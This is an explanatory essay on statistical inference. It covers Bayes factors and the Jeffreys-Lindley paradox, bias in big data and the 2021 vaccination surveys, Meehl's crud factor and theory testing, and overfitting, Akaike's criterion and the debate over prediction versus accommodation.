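The calculation uses a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Here the null hypothesis is that the average is exactly zero, and the alternative is that it has some other value. To calculate the probability of the data under the alternative, the researcher has to specify beforehand how plausible each of those other values is. This is called a prior. One common choice is a bell curve centred on zero. If its standard deviation is 1, the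 same as that of the individual cases, the Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis in a large sample is about:

√n × e^(−z²/2)

Suppose z is 3, which gives a p-value of 0.0027. Then e^(−z²/2) is about 1/90, and the verdict depends on the number of cases:

| Cases | Estimated average | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.0027 | about 9 to 1 for an effect |
| 8,100 | 0.033 | 0.0027 | about even |
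| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.0027 | about 11 to 1 for no effect |

With a million cases, a z of 3 means an estimated average of only 0.003. If the true average is zero, the chance of an estimate between 0.0029 and 0.0031 is about 9 in 10,000. If the true average comes from the prior, which spreads its probability mostly between −2 and 2, that chance is less than 1 in 10,000. So the data are unlikely under the null hypothesis but even less likely under the alternative. The p-value doesn't reflect this because it is calculated from the null hypothesis alone. The larger z is, the more cases it takes before the data favor the null hypothesis. At z = 5, physicists' usual threshold for a discovery, it would take more than 70 billion.

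The result also depends heavily on the prior. The full formula multiplies the Bayes factor by the prior's standard deviation, which is 1 in the calculation above. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same million cases favour an effect by about 9 to 1. With 100, they favour the null hypothesis by about 1,100 to 1. In most Bayesian estimates, the prior matters less as data accumulate, but here its width continues to matter, so researchers can't express ignorance with an infinitely wide prior. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, therefore treats the paradox as a difficulty within Bayesian statistics as well as a conflict with p-values.

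Some critics deny that there is a real paradox. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) objects that z can't stay fixed as the number of cases grows if the null hypothesis is false. If the true average were 0.3, for example, z would be about 3 with 100 cases and 300 with a million. This is correct, but a researcher who has a million cases and a z of 3 still needs to interpret that result. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) removes the dependence on sample size by constructing priors that express complete indifference to it.

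A deeper objection is that hardly anyone believes an effect is exactly zero. Cousins quotes the statisticians Gelman and Rubin, who write that realistic priors in social science don't concentrate probability at zero. The statistician Joseph Kadane spent 15 years looking for a null hypothesis he could seriously believe, and found only one, which involved testing an astrologer. Cousins replies that physicists often do believe their null hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that a photon has no mass. The paradox arises even when the null hypothesis allows a range of values, as long as that range is much narrower than the standard error and the standard error is much narrower than the range the alternative allows.

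This condition makes the paradox much more relevant to physics than to most of social science. In a study of a million people, the standard error of an average is a thousandth of a standard deviation, and few social scientists would expect a real effect to be much smaller than that. But even someone who rejects Bayes factors can see from the table that the same p-value, 0.0027, accompanies an estimate of 0.3 in the small study and 0.003 in the large one.

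### Why size does not cure bias

The calculations so far assume a random sample, but many large data sets contain whoever chose to answer or happened to leave a record. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average from any sample:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the population between people's answers and whether they are in the sample. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The formula is pure algebra and holds for any sampling method, provided the recorded answers are accurate.

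Random sampling keeps ρ small, around one divided by the square root of the population size. For the Americans who voted in 2016, that is less than 0.0001. When people decide whether to answer a poll, nothing keeps ρ that small. Using a large survey from the 2016 election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump.

Meng then roughly guessed that all the polls before that election together reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If half of all voters supported Trump, a ρ of −0.005 would mean that 0.95% of his supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The formula gives an error of 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. The polls would therefore put his support at 47.5% instead of 50%.

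If researchers treated the 2.3 million people as a random sample, they would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, and their estimate would be about 75 standard errors from the truth. A test would almost certainly reject the true hypothesis that half of voters supported Trump. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes researchers more confident in a wrong conclusion.

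Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a similar bias among 60,000 respondents to a 2024 election survey. Before weighting, which counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily, the survey's estimate of Trump's vote share was off by about 13 percentage points in a typical state. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 19 people. That was hardly better than the estimate from the 88 respondents in Wyoming, which was equivalent to a random sample of 17. Chooi cut the typical error to 5 points by assuming the bias was the same as in 2016, which works only if the bias stays similar from one election to the next.

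A larger dataset helps if it covers most of the population. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a 1% survey to which 60% of people respond. The records estimate the average more accurately unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times that of the survey. If the records cover only half the population, the limit is about 13 times.

### The vaccination surveys

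In 2021, three American surveys asked people whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccination. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared the answers with official counts of first doses:

| Survey | Average number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
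| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 percentage points |

In April, the Facebook survey estimated the national vaccination rate no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. The 95% confidence intervals from the Axios-Ipsos survey contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, but those from the Facebook survey were so narrow that they had almost no chance of containing it.

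The Facebook survey overestimated uptake partly because it reached too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and its weights did not correct for education. But the Census survey corrected for education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues emphasized recruitment more. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, its error grew by just one point.

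Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure. However, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar contrast in India, where a survey with about 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with about 2,700.

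Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the criticism in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said that they had built it to detect sudden rises in symptoms and to compare places. A bias that is similar everywhere has little effect on such comparisons. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. They also objected that Meng's measure doesn't separate biased sampling from inaccurate answers.

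Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's ranking of the states improved greatly between March and May, but that the survey exaggerated how quickly vaccination was rising. The two groups mostly disagree about what the survey was for. Meng also stresses that data quality depends on the question, so the same survey can be as informative as a random sample of ten people for estimating a national rate and as a random sample of thousands for ranking states.

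### Proposed remedies

In its 2016 statement, the American Statistical Association warned that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. It advised against basing a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It listed alternatives, including confidence intervals and Bayesian methods, but did not choose a replacement.

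The simplest improvement is to report the effect size with a confidence interval, as Shalizi recommends. If a million cases give an average of 0.01 standard deviations, the 95% interval runs from 0.008 to 0.012, so a reader can see that the effect is real but tiny. If 100 cases give an average of 0.2, the result is barely significant, and the interval runs from almost zero to 0.4. Adding the interval also largely answers Spanos's objection that an effect size alone ignores uncertainty. However, the interval can't correct for a biased sample, as the Facebook survey showed.

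In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. This would make little difference to the large-sample problem, because an average 0.01 standard deviations from zero would still typically become significant at about 79,000 cases, instead of 38,000.

Lehmann proposed in 1958 that the significance threshold should fall as the sample grows. In 1982, Good suggested a rule of thumb: multiply the p-value by √(n/100). With a million cases, a p-value of 0.0027 becomes 0.27 and is no longer significant, which broadly agrees with the Bayes factor. But the correction grows only as √n, so it can't offset a p-value that shrinks exponentially. In the first table, the p-value for a million cases would rise only from about 10^−23 to 10^−21. A falling threshold therefore helps with borderline results from large samples, but not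 with trivial effects backed by very strong evidence.

In 2019, Wasserstein and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using the term "statistically significant". This would remove a misleading label, but anyone who searches thousands of variables would still need a rule for deciding which to pursue.

Spanos prefers severity assessment, a method he developed with the philosopher Deborah Mayo. After a significant result, the researcher considers claims that the effect is at least a certain size. The severity of such a claim is the probability that the test would have given a less extreme result if the effect were exactly that size. A z of 3 gives the same p-value with 100 cases as with a million, but the largest effect that passes with a severity of 0.8 is 0.22 standard deviations with 100 cases and 0.002 with a million.

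For simple tests like this one, though, the figures equal the lower limits of one-sided 80% confidence intervals. Spanos argues that the reasoning behind the figures is different, but they give little new information to a researcher who already reports intervals.

One of Spanos's main examples is also weaker than it looks. Abouk and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.004, with a standard error of 0.002, from 24.7 million records. Spanos calculates that the largest effect the data support with a severity of 0.977 is 0.0000001, and he blames the sample size. But any result two standard errors from zero supports an effect of roughly zero at that severity, even with only 100 cases. At a severity of 0.8, which Spanos uses in other examples, the 24.7 million records support an effect of at least 0.0023. His calculation shows that the result was barely significant, which was already clear from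 its p-value of 0.045.

A more direct remedy is to replace the null hypothesis of no effect. The researcher decides beforehand on the smallest effect of interest and tests whether the real effect is larger. Suppose the gardener decides that fertiliser is worth buying only if it adds at least 2 cm. In the earlier example of 25,000 plants, the gap of one millimetre is more than 35 standard errors below 2 cm, so the gardener can confidently conclude that the fertiliser isn't worth buying. With this kind of test, extra cases make it easier to tell whether an effect is large enough to matter.

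The difficulty is choosing the smallest effect of interest. The gardener can work it out from the price of fertiliser and tomatoes, but researchers often have no comparable guide. In particle physics there may be no effect too small to matter because, as Cousins points out, a small but precisely measured effect can provide evidence about physics at very high energies.

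## What a significant result says about a theory

If fertilised tomatoes grow taller, the gardener has evidence that the fertiliser works. The result is much weaker evidence that the soil was short of nitrogen, because many other theories also predict taller plants. Researchers often treat a significant result as support for the theory that led them to run the test. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that in psychology this support is weak, and that better data make it weaker.

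### Meehl's paradox

Meehl's argument has five premises.

1. A theory in physics usually predicts a number, or at least the shape of a curve. More precise data leave less room for error around the prediction, so a false theory is less likely to pass.
2. A theory in psychology usually predicts only a direction, for example that girls score higher than boys on some test.
3. The true difference between two groups is almost never exactly zero.
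4. A theory that has nothing to do with the facts still picks the right direction half the time.
5. With enough data, a test detects any difference, however small.

As psychologists collect more data, a worthless theory's chance of getting a significant result in its favour approaches one half, whereas in physics its chance of surviving approaches zero. Both fields use the same mathematics, and more data make it easier to reject the hypothesis being tested. But physicists test the number their theory predicts, while psychologists test a null hypothesis they hope to reject.

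Meehl gets the figure of one half by imagining two urns, one containing every possible theory about some topic and the other every possible experiment. Someone draws one of each and pretends that the theory predicts a higher score for the experimental group. This prediction will be right half the time. Real psychologists should do better, since even the theories of Meehl's "late, uneducated grandmother" had some truth in them. Meehl compares a successful directional prediction to a meteorological theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April, in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

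### Two predictions about the same plants

The same data from the gardener's tomatoes can test one theory weakly and another strongly. Suppose one theory predicts only that a new fertiliser makes plants taller. Another predicts, from the nitrogen in each dose, that it adds exactly 8 cm. Half the plants get the fertiliser, and heights have a standard deviation of 4 cm, as before. The first theory passes if the fertilised plants are significantly taller in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. The second passes if the measured difference in height is not significantly different from 8 cm.

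Now suppose both theories are worthless and the true effect is equally likely to be anything from 20 cm shorter to 20 cm taller.

| Plants | Gap needed to pass "taller" | Chance that a worthless theory passes | Gap needed to pass "8 cm taller" | Chance that a worthless theory passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | above 4.7 cm | 38% | 2.5 to 13.5 cm | 28% |
| 800 | above 0.47 cm | 49% | 7.4 to 8.6 cm | 2.8% |
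| 80,000 | above 0.05 cm | 50% | 7.94 to 8.06 cm | 0.3% |

With eight plants, a prediction of the effect's direction and a prediction that the effect is 8 cm are about equally easy to pass. With 80,000 plants, a correct directional theory nearly always passes, but a worthless one passes half the time, so passing only doubles the odds that the theory is right. A theory that correctly predicts 8 cm passes 95% of the time, and passing multiplies the odds that it is right by about 340.

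In the earlier example of searching a wide table, a significant result multiplied the odds that a hypothesis was true by 16. That calculation assumed that the effect is exactly zero when a hypothesis is false, so a false hypothesis would pass the test only 5% of the time. If no effect is exactly zero, a false theory passes far more often.

### The crud factor

Meehl's evidence for his third premise came from a questionnaire given to more than 55,000 final-year high school pupils in Minnesota. He and the psychologist David Lykken compared 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference, club membership and interest in woodworking, and found significant associations in 91% of the pairs. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) later gave the figures as 57,000 pupils and 92% of 990 pairs. If the variables had been unrelated,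 only about 50 pairs should have been significant, but about 910 were, most with p-values below one in a million.

Some of the differences were fairly large. For example, 83% of Baptist pupils said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. But with 57,000 pupils, a correlation of only about 0.02 between two yes-or-no answers gives a p-value of one in a million. The Minnesota data therefore show that nearly everything in the questionnaire was related to nearly everything else, but not that most of the relationships were strong.

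Meehl insisted that these background correlations, which he called the crud factor, are "facts about the world" rather than false positives. They arise because people's traits share causes. In one of his examples, a father's religion should be related to how quickly his child names colours, because religion is related to social class, and class to vocabulary and to how hard a child tries at school tasks. These links explain the correlation without any interesting theory of religion or colour.

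In *Everything Is Correlated*, a collection of writings on the subject, the independent writer Gwern Branwen used a simulation to show that chance does not explain such correlations. Among 1,000 unrelated variables generated for 1,000 cases, only about 0.2% of the pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.1 in either direction, and with 57,000 cases practically none would. Unlike chance correlations, the crud factor doesn't shrink as cases are added. A stricter threshold or a second sample would not remove it either, because another large group of Minnesota pupils would show much the same differences.

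The crud factor can also produce significant results for worthless theories in studies of ordinary size. Meehl supposes that the typical correlation between two variables in some field is 0.30. A psychologist picks a theory and two variables at random, and pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation. The psychologist then splits people at the midpoint of the first variable and compares the two halves on the second, where they should differ by about 0.48 standard deviations. With 37 people in each half, which Meehl found typical in a few journals, the test has 64% power. The guessed direction is right half the time, so the worthless theory succeeds in 32% of studies, rather than the 5% one might expect from the significance threshold.

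Meehl thought even 32% was too low, because psychologists can guess the direction of a result from common sense. Someone with a completely mistaken theory of intelligence would still expect scores on two ability tests to rise together, and would usually be right.

More data can weaken this kind of test. Suppose the crud factor in a field is 0.1, and a correct theory would produce a correlation of 0.3. With 100 people, the correct theory gets a significant result 92% of the time and a worthless one 13% of the time, so a significant result multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by about seven. With 10,000 people, the figures are 100% and 50%, so a significant result only doubles the odds. The larger study is still more useful because it shows clearly whether the correlation is nearer 0.3 or 0.1, but a researcher who reports only that the correlation is positive and significant leaves that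 information out.

The paradox concerns explanatory theories. Meehl said most of his criticism did not apply to practical prediction, such as using a certain inkblot-test response to predict suicide risk. A clinic that only wants to predict may find a correlation valuable even if a theorist would consider it crud.

### Do randomised experiments escape?

Baptists and Lutherans differ before any study begins, as do cat owners and dog owners. When people are instead assigned to groups at random, the groups differ only by chance before treatment, so the study only has to test whether the treatment has any effect.

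In 1967 Meehl thought that an experimental treatment would nearly always have some effect on the outcome. He cited evidence that people who learn a list of syllables while smelling peppermint recall it better if they smell peppermint again, and that people solve problems slightly less well in a messy room. He also predicted that, given enough people and reliable measurements, hungry people would name colours better or worse than well-fed people, because hunger raises general alertness. Random assignment would show that hunger caused the difference, but a researcher with a mistaken theory about hunger and colour could still claim that the result supported it.

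The psychologist Oakes disagreed in a 1975 article, which *Everything Is Correlated* excerpts. He accepted that the null hypothesis is probably false when people sort themselves into groups, but not in true experiments. His example was a study of 23,000 American pupils, 13,000 of whom received special teaching in reading and mathematics for two hours a day. Their progress did not differ significantly from that of the other 10,000.

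This is good evidence against the claim that a large enough study always gives a significant result in practice, but it can't show that the effect was exactly zero. If the pupils counted as independent cases, a study of that size would have about 80% power to detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

By 1990 Meehl had limited his claim to studies whose conclusions depend on traits people bring with them, including experiments such as one testing whether a treatment affects introverts more than extraverts. Lykken and several graduate students thought he had conceded too much. *Null regions*, a later paper on statistical inference, also warns that an experimental manipulation may affect the outcome even when the variable it was meant to change does not.

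Oakes still seems right that randomisation removes the main source of crud, even if many treatments have some small effect of their own.

### Does a worthless theory succeed half the time?

The philosopher Herbert Keuth objected in 1973 that Meehl had no basis for the figure of one half. Keuth argued that a researcher can't calculate the probability of rejecting a hypothesis before seeing any data without knowing how probable that hypothesis and all its alternatives are, and nobody knows this. Meehl later cited a 1975 rebuttal by Swoyer and Monson.

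Meehl had already answered part of this objection in the original paper. His argument requires only that true differences are rarely exactly zero. Beyond that, their size doesn't matter, because if a coin toss decides which group to call "experimental", any difference will favour that group half the time.

Keuth's objection is stronger against claims about real studies, which can't detect every difference. How often they miss one depends on the size of the true differences, which Meehl admitted nobody knew. The figure of one half is therefore sound for a worthless theory in an enormous study, but the 32% in his later example depends on an assumed crud factor of 0.30.

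In 1985, Serlin and Lapsley raised a different objection in *Rationality in Psychological Research*. They considered Meehl's example purely imaginary because psychologists deduce the direction of an effect from their theories and never assign it at random.

Meehl imagined drawing theories from an urn to work out how often a theory with no merit would succeed, not to describe how psychologists choose theories. Readers need to know this to judge how impressive a success is. Similarly, a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Serlin and Lapsley are right that real predictions aren't random, but common sense may explain the success of those predictions just as well as the theory does.

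Meehl gave a similar answer to critics who said that nobody can define the set of all possible theories precisely enough to calculate probabilities. He replied that significance tests depend on the set of all experiments anyone might ever run, which is just as vague.

### Asking for more than a direction

Serlin and Lapsley's remedy, the good-enough principle, applies the idea of a smallest effect of interest to theories rather than to practical decisions. Before an experiment, the researcher states how large a difference must be to count as support for the theory.

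Predicting the size of an effect as well as its direction makes the test harder, even for a theory that picks its direction at random. In the fertiliser example, where true effects range evenly from −20 to 20 cm, a worthless theory that predicts taller plants passes 50% of the time with unlimited data. If it must predict a gain of at least 5 cm, it passes 37.5% of the time. If it must predict a gain of between 6 and 10 cm, it passes only 10% of the time. An upper limit makes the test much harder because, without one, a theory that predicts "at least 5 cm" also passes when the gain is 19 cm.

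Serlin and Lapsley argue that physicists need some tolerance around their predictions too. No theory is exactly true, so a perfectly precise measurement would refute every numerical prediction. If the fertiliser really adds 8.2 cm, a test on the gardener's 80,000 plants will almost certainly reject the prediction of 8 cm, even though the theory may be nearly right.

It is difficult to decide what is good enough. Serlin and Lapsley suggest basing the tolerance on the error of the best experimental technique in the field. This suits a theory that already predicts a number, but a theory that predicts only "taller" gives no reason to set the minimum at 5 cm rather than half a centimetre. If the minimum is smaller than the crud factor, worthless theories will still pass often. When researchers have no better basis for choosing, *Null regions* proposes using an estimate of the crud factor as the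 range of effects too small to count.

### How large is the crud factor?

That proposal needs a good estimate, which psychologists mostly lack. Meehl wrote that neither he nor anyone else had accurate information about the average size of the crud factor. In 1968 Lykken guessed that unrelated psychological variables would correlate at about 0.20 if researchers could measure them perfectly. Meehl found typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 among the clinical scales of a well-known personality questionnaire, but people answered all those scales by the same method in one sitting, which probably raised the correlations.

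More recent work has not settled the question. *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'* (2021) used two large samples from aggression research to estimate the crud factor's minimum size. Some psychologists suppose that it is as large as 0.10 in certain fields. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* found that even the non-significant correlations in published studies were larger on average than they would be if the true correlations were zero. This could reflect the crud factor, or many of the studies could have had too few cases to detect real effects.

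The size of the crud factor matters most in studies of moderate size. With 100 people, a worthless theory succeeds about 13% of the time if the crud factor is 0.1, 32% if it is 0.2 and 46% if it is 0.3. With 10,000 people, it succeeds about half the time in all three cases.

*Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) reviewed how psychologists use the term "crud factor" and found that many misunderstand it. Researchers often use it to dismiss effects that are significant but tiny. Orben and Lakens's definition, which *The regression trap* quotes, refers to real correlations that arise because causes connect all the variables in a data set. By contrast, *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* describes the crud factor as the idea that correlations between 0 and 0.20 are "nothing but noise". Someone who calls a correlation crud in this second sense is claiming that it arose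 by chance, which a large sample can refute. Orben and Lakens concluded that the concept needs more work before it can be useful in research.

A correlation can be compared with the usual background correlations in its field rather than with zero. *The Crud Factor*, an interactive web page, treats background correlations as a bell curve centred on zero. If that curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, a correlation of 0.1 among 57,000 people is ordinary, with a p-value of about 0.32. A standard test would place the same correlation about 24 standard errors from zero. Beyond about 100 cases, extra data mostly measure the background more precisely.

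If a causal effect is as large as the standard deviation of the background, even the best rule that uses only the correlation will mistake one for the other about 31% of the time. Random assignment can help because it provides a different kind of evidence. The method depends on which variables the researcher counts as background. A questionnaire full of similar ability tests would give a much higher figure than one that mixes ability with hobbies and birth order.

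### Gelman's rereading

In a January 2026 blog post titled *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, the statistician Andrew Gelman admitted that he had read Meehl's paper several times and missed its main point. He had taken it as another attack on significance tests and overlooked the comparison with physics. Gelman trained in physics and was already used to testing a model he believed in until it failed.

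Gelman illustrates this with astronomy. More data showed that planets do not move in the circles Copernicus proposed, and astronomers learned something by replacing the circles with Kepler's ellipses. Later data exposed faults in that model too. But when psychologists reject the hypothesis that two variables are unrelated, they learn mainly that they have enough data to estimate a larger model. They probably already knew that the hypothesis was false.

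When a reader asked Gelman why psychologists shouldn't test strong models, as physicists do, he replied, "There are just too many things going on in a person's head." Even the best-known mathematical models of social behaviour, such as prospect theory (which describes how people choose between risky options), are in his view gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit exactly. He recommends that researchers build the best model they can, collect data until they can see how to improve it, and repeat, rather than judge models by how decisively the data reject a null hypothesis that nobody believed.

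This would make better use of large data sets, because extra cases would help researchers find where a model goes wrong. It wouldn't fully replace the hard test that Meehl admired. A researcher who can revise a model after every failure needs a way to tell whether the revision improved it or only made it fit the latest data.

Some commenters thought Gelman and Meehl had drawn the contrast between physics and psychology too sharply. One pointed out that theories in physics also contain measured constants, so their predictions are narrow ranges. Another replied that some areas of psychology, including research on perception, memory and rapid decisions, already make precise numerical predictions. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how quickly he forgot lists of nonsense syllables, and researchers still get the same forgetting curves.

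These successes depend on careful control and on measuring a few people many times. Nonsense syllables work well because people associate them with little else in their lives. The same reader thought that current models could predict fairly well whether someone would recognise a patch of colour from earlier in an experiment, but was not confident that they could predict whether a stranger's face on a bus would remind someone of a childhood holiday.

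## Overfitting, and why very large models can escape it

When a researcher revises a model of tomato growth to fit the data better, the model may capture how tomatoes grow in general, or only chance features of the tomatoes in the sample. To find out which, statisticians compare the model's error on the cases used to fit it with its error on new cases of the same kind. The difference is called the generalisation gap, and it tends to be large when a model overfits.

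### A curve through eight plants

Suppose the gardener gives eight plants doses of fertiliser from 0 to 7 grams. Unknown to the gardener, plants that get d grams grow to an average of 50 + 6d − 0.5d² cm, so each extra gram helps less than the one before, and the seventh slightly reduces growth. Individual heights vary around this average with a standard deviation of 4 cm.

The gardener fits polynomials by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared errors. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line with two parameters. Degree 2 adds a multiple of d², degree 3 a multiple of d³, and so on. At degree 7 the curve has eight parameters and passes through all eight points. The table gives squared errors averaged over many repetitions of the experiment. In each repetition, the new plants get the same eight doses.

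| Degree | Parameters | Error on fitted plants | Bias² | Variance | Error on new plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52.1 | 38.1 | 2 | 56.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 17.3 | 5.3 | 4 | 25.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 32 |

The last column follows from the bias-variance decomposition:

average squared error on new cases = noise + bias² + variance

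Noise is the scatter that no curve can predict, and here it equals 4², or 16. Bias is the difference between the true average height and the average of the fitted curves over all repetitions. Variance measures how much the fitted curve changes from one repetition to the next.

The straight line can't match the true curve, which bends, but it still predicts better than the degree-5 polynomial, which could have matched it exactly. With eight plants, the polynomial's extra parameters add more error through variance than they remove by reducing bias. The table also understates how badly the degree-7 polynomial can predict, because the new plants get the same doses as the old ones. For a plant that gets 8 grams, the typical error is about 7 cm for the quadratic and about 4.5 metres for the degree-7 polynomial.

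For curves of degree 2 or higher, the generalisation gap is 16 × (1 + k/n) − 16 × (1 − k/n) = 32k/n, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of plants. For the degree 7 curve, the gap is 32 with eight plants, 3.2 with 80 and 0.32 with 800. Adding cases therefore shrinks the gap for a fixed model, but adding variables usually widens it, because each variable added to an equation brings another parameter.

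Statistical learning theory generalises this result. It guarantees a small gap, given enough cases, for any set of models with finite capacity, which measures how flexibly the set can fit data (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Suppose a shopper sorts mangoes into good and bad by drawing a straight line on a chart of colour against softness. A line can separate three well-placed mangoes however the shopper labels them, but this is impossible with any four, so straight lines have a capacity of three. The guarantee holds for any source of data, provided old and new cases are drawn independently from that same source.

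Capacity often rises with the number of parameters, but not always. The family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite capacity, because a large enough α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably placed points. Dividing the number of data points by the number of parameters, as Hansen and Succi do, would make this family look very restrictive.

### False positives and changes in the world

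Overfitting is easy to confuse with false positives, which are another reason why a finding can fail on new data. But a model can contain many false positives without predicting badly, as Smith's simulations with 1,000 cases showed. A model can also overfit badly when the effect it describes is real, as the gardener's curve of degree 7 does even though the fertiliser works.

A model can also fail because the world has changed. The gardener's equation, if fitted in a cool spring, may predict other plants from that spring very well and then fail in a heatwave. Testing it on spare plants from the same spring would expose overfitting but not this weakness. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compare errors in psychology and machine learning in *The worst of both worlds*. They find that a prominent problem in machine learning is that the data used to develop a model often differ from the data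 it is later applied to. For psychology, they put more emphasis on small, noisy samples and flexible analysis.

### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict without collecting new data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the formula:

score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting version − number of parameters

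The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data, so a closer fit raises it. Subtracting the number of parameters corrects for the part of the fit that is due to chance. In the gardener's example, each parameter beyond the third lowers the error on fitted plants by 2 and raises the error on new plants by 2. If the gardener knows how much heights scatter, each of these changes corresponds to half a unit of log-likelihood, so subtracting one unit per parameter corrects for both. Apart from a constant, the average scores for the six curves in the table, in order, are −14.0, −6.3, −5.5, −6.0, −7.0 and −8.0. They give the same ranking as the errors on new plants.

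In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to explain why scientists should care about simplicity. They argued that a model with fewer parameters deserves some preference because it is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. This argument doesn't require believing that nature is simple. Akaike's formula gives the improvement in fit that would justify adding one more parameter.

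The philosopher John Norton disagrees in *Model Selection*, arguing that no universal principle of parsimony exists and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the classical case for simple sets of models does not depend on simple models being true more often. Both points apply to the tomatoes. The penalty for eight parameters is the same whatever makes plants grow, but the quadratic predicts well only because the heights follow a gentle bend. If they had followed a sawtooth, no low-degree polynomial would have predicted them well.

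Akaike's criterion also gives little protection to someone who searches a table with many variables. A useless variable raises the score whenever it improves the log-likelihood by more than one, which happens about 16% of the time in a large sample. Of 1,000 such variables tested one at a time, about 160 would pass, roughly three times as many as with a significance threshold of 0.05.

### Predicting data and accommodating them

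A theory accommodates data if someone built it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them but wasn't built to. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether prediction gives a theory more support than accommodation does. In the 1840s William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

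Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie Accommodator builds her theory from all of it, while Penny Predictor builds hers from the first part and then predicts the rest accurately.

Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust than Annie's depends on what else people know. How they arrived at their theories makes no difference if the theories are the same, or if anyone can compare their Akaike scores. But an outsider who knows only that both theories fit has more reason to trust Penny's. If she had overfitted the first part of the data, her theory would probably have failed on the second, whereas Annie could have achieved her good fit by overfitting.

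The opposing view is that only a theory's content and the evidence for it matter. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some other ground in its favour, and that this ground, not the timing, gives it extra support. A lucky guess therefore gets no extra support from being made before the data are seen. It would also be odd if how strongly the same data supported the same theory depended on what the theorist had been thinking.

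Some philosophers went much further than Hitchcock and Sober. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that data used to build a theory can't support it at all, because the data had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson gave a counterexample in which someone repeatedly draws a ticket from an urn of black and white tickets, putting it back each time, and then proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though the hypothesis was based entirely on them.

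Patrick Maher's example favours prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the irregular results and predicts heads on the next toss. Another person calls all 99 correctly beforehand and also predicts heads. Almost anyone would trust the second person more, because a reliable method, however unlikely, is a better explanation than 99 lucky guesses. But Marc Lange pointed out that this difference in trust nearly disappears if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, because the pattern is then obvious to everyone and a successful prediction adds little.

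Lange's variation suggests that prediction matters as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, reports that this moderate view, called weak predictivism, is widely accepted, while the claim that prediction is better in itself is heavily criticized. Dellsén adds that accommodation has its own advantage. Accommodated data are less likely to be fraudulent, because nobody can fake data to suit a theory that doesn't exist yet.

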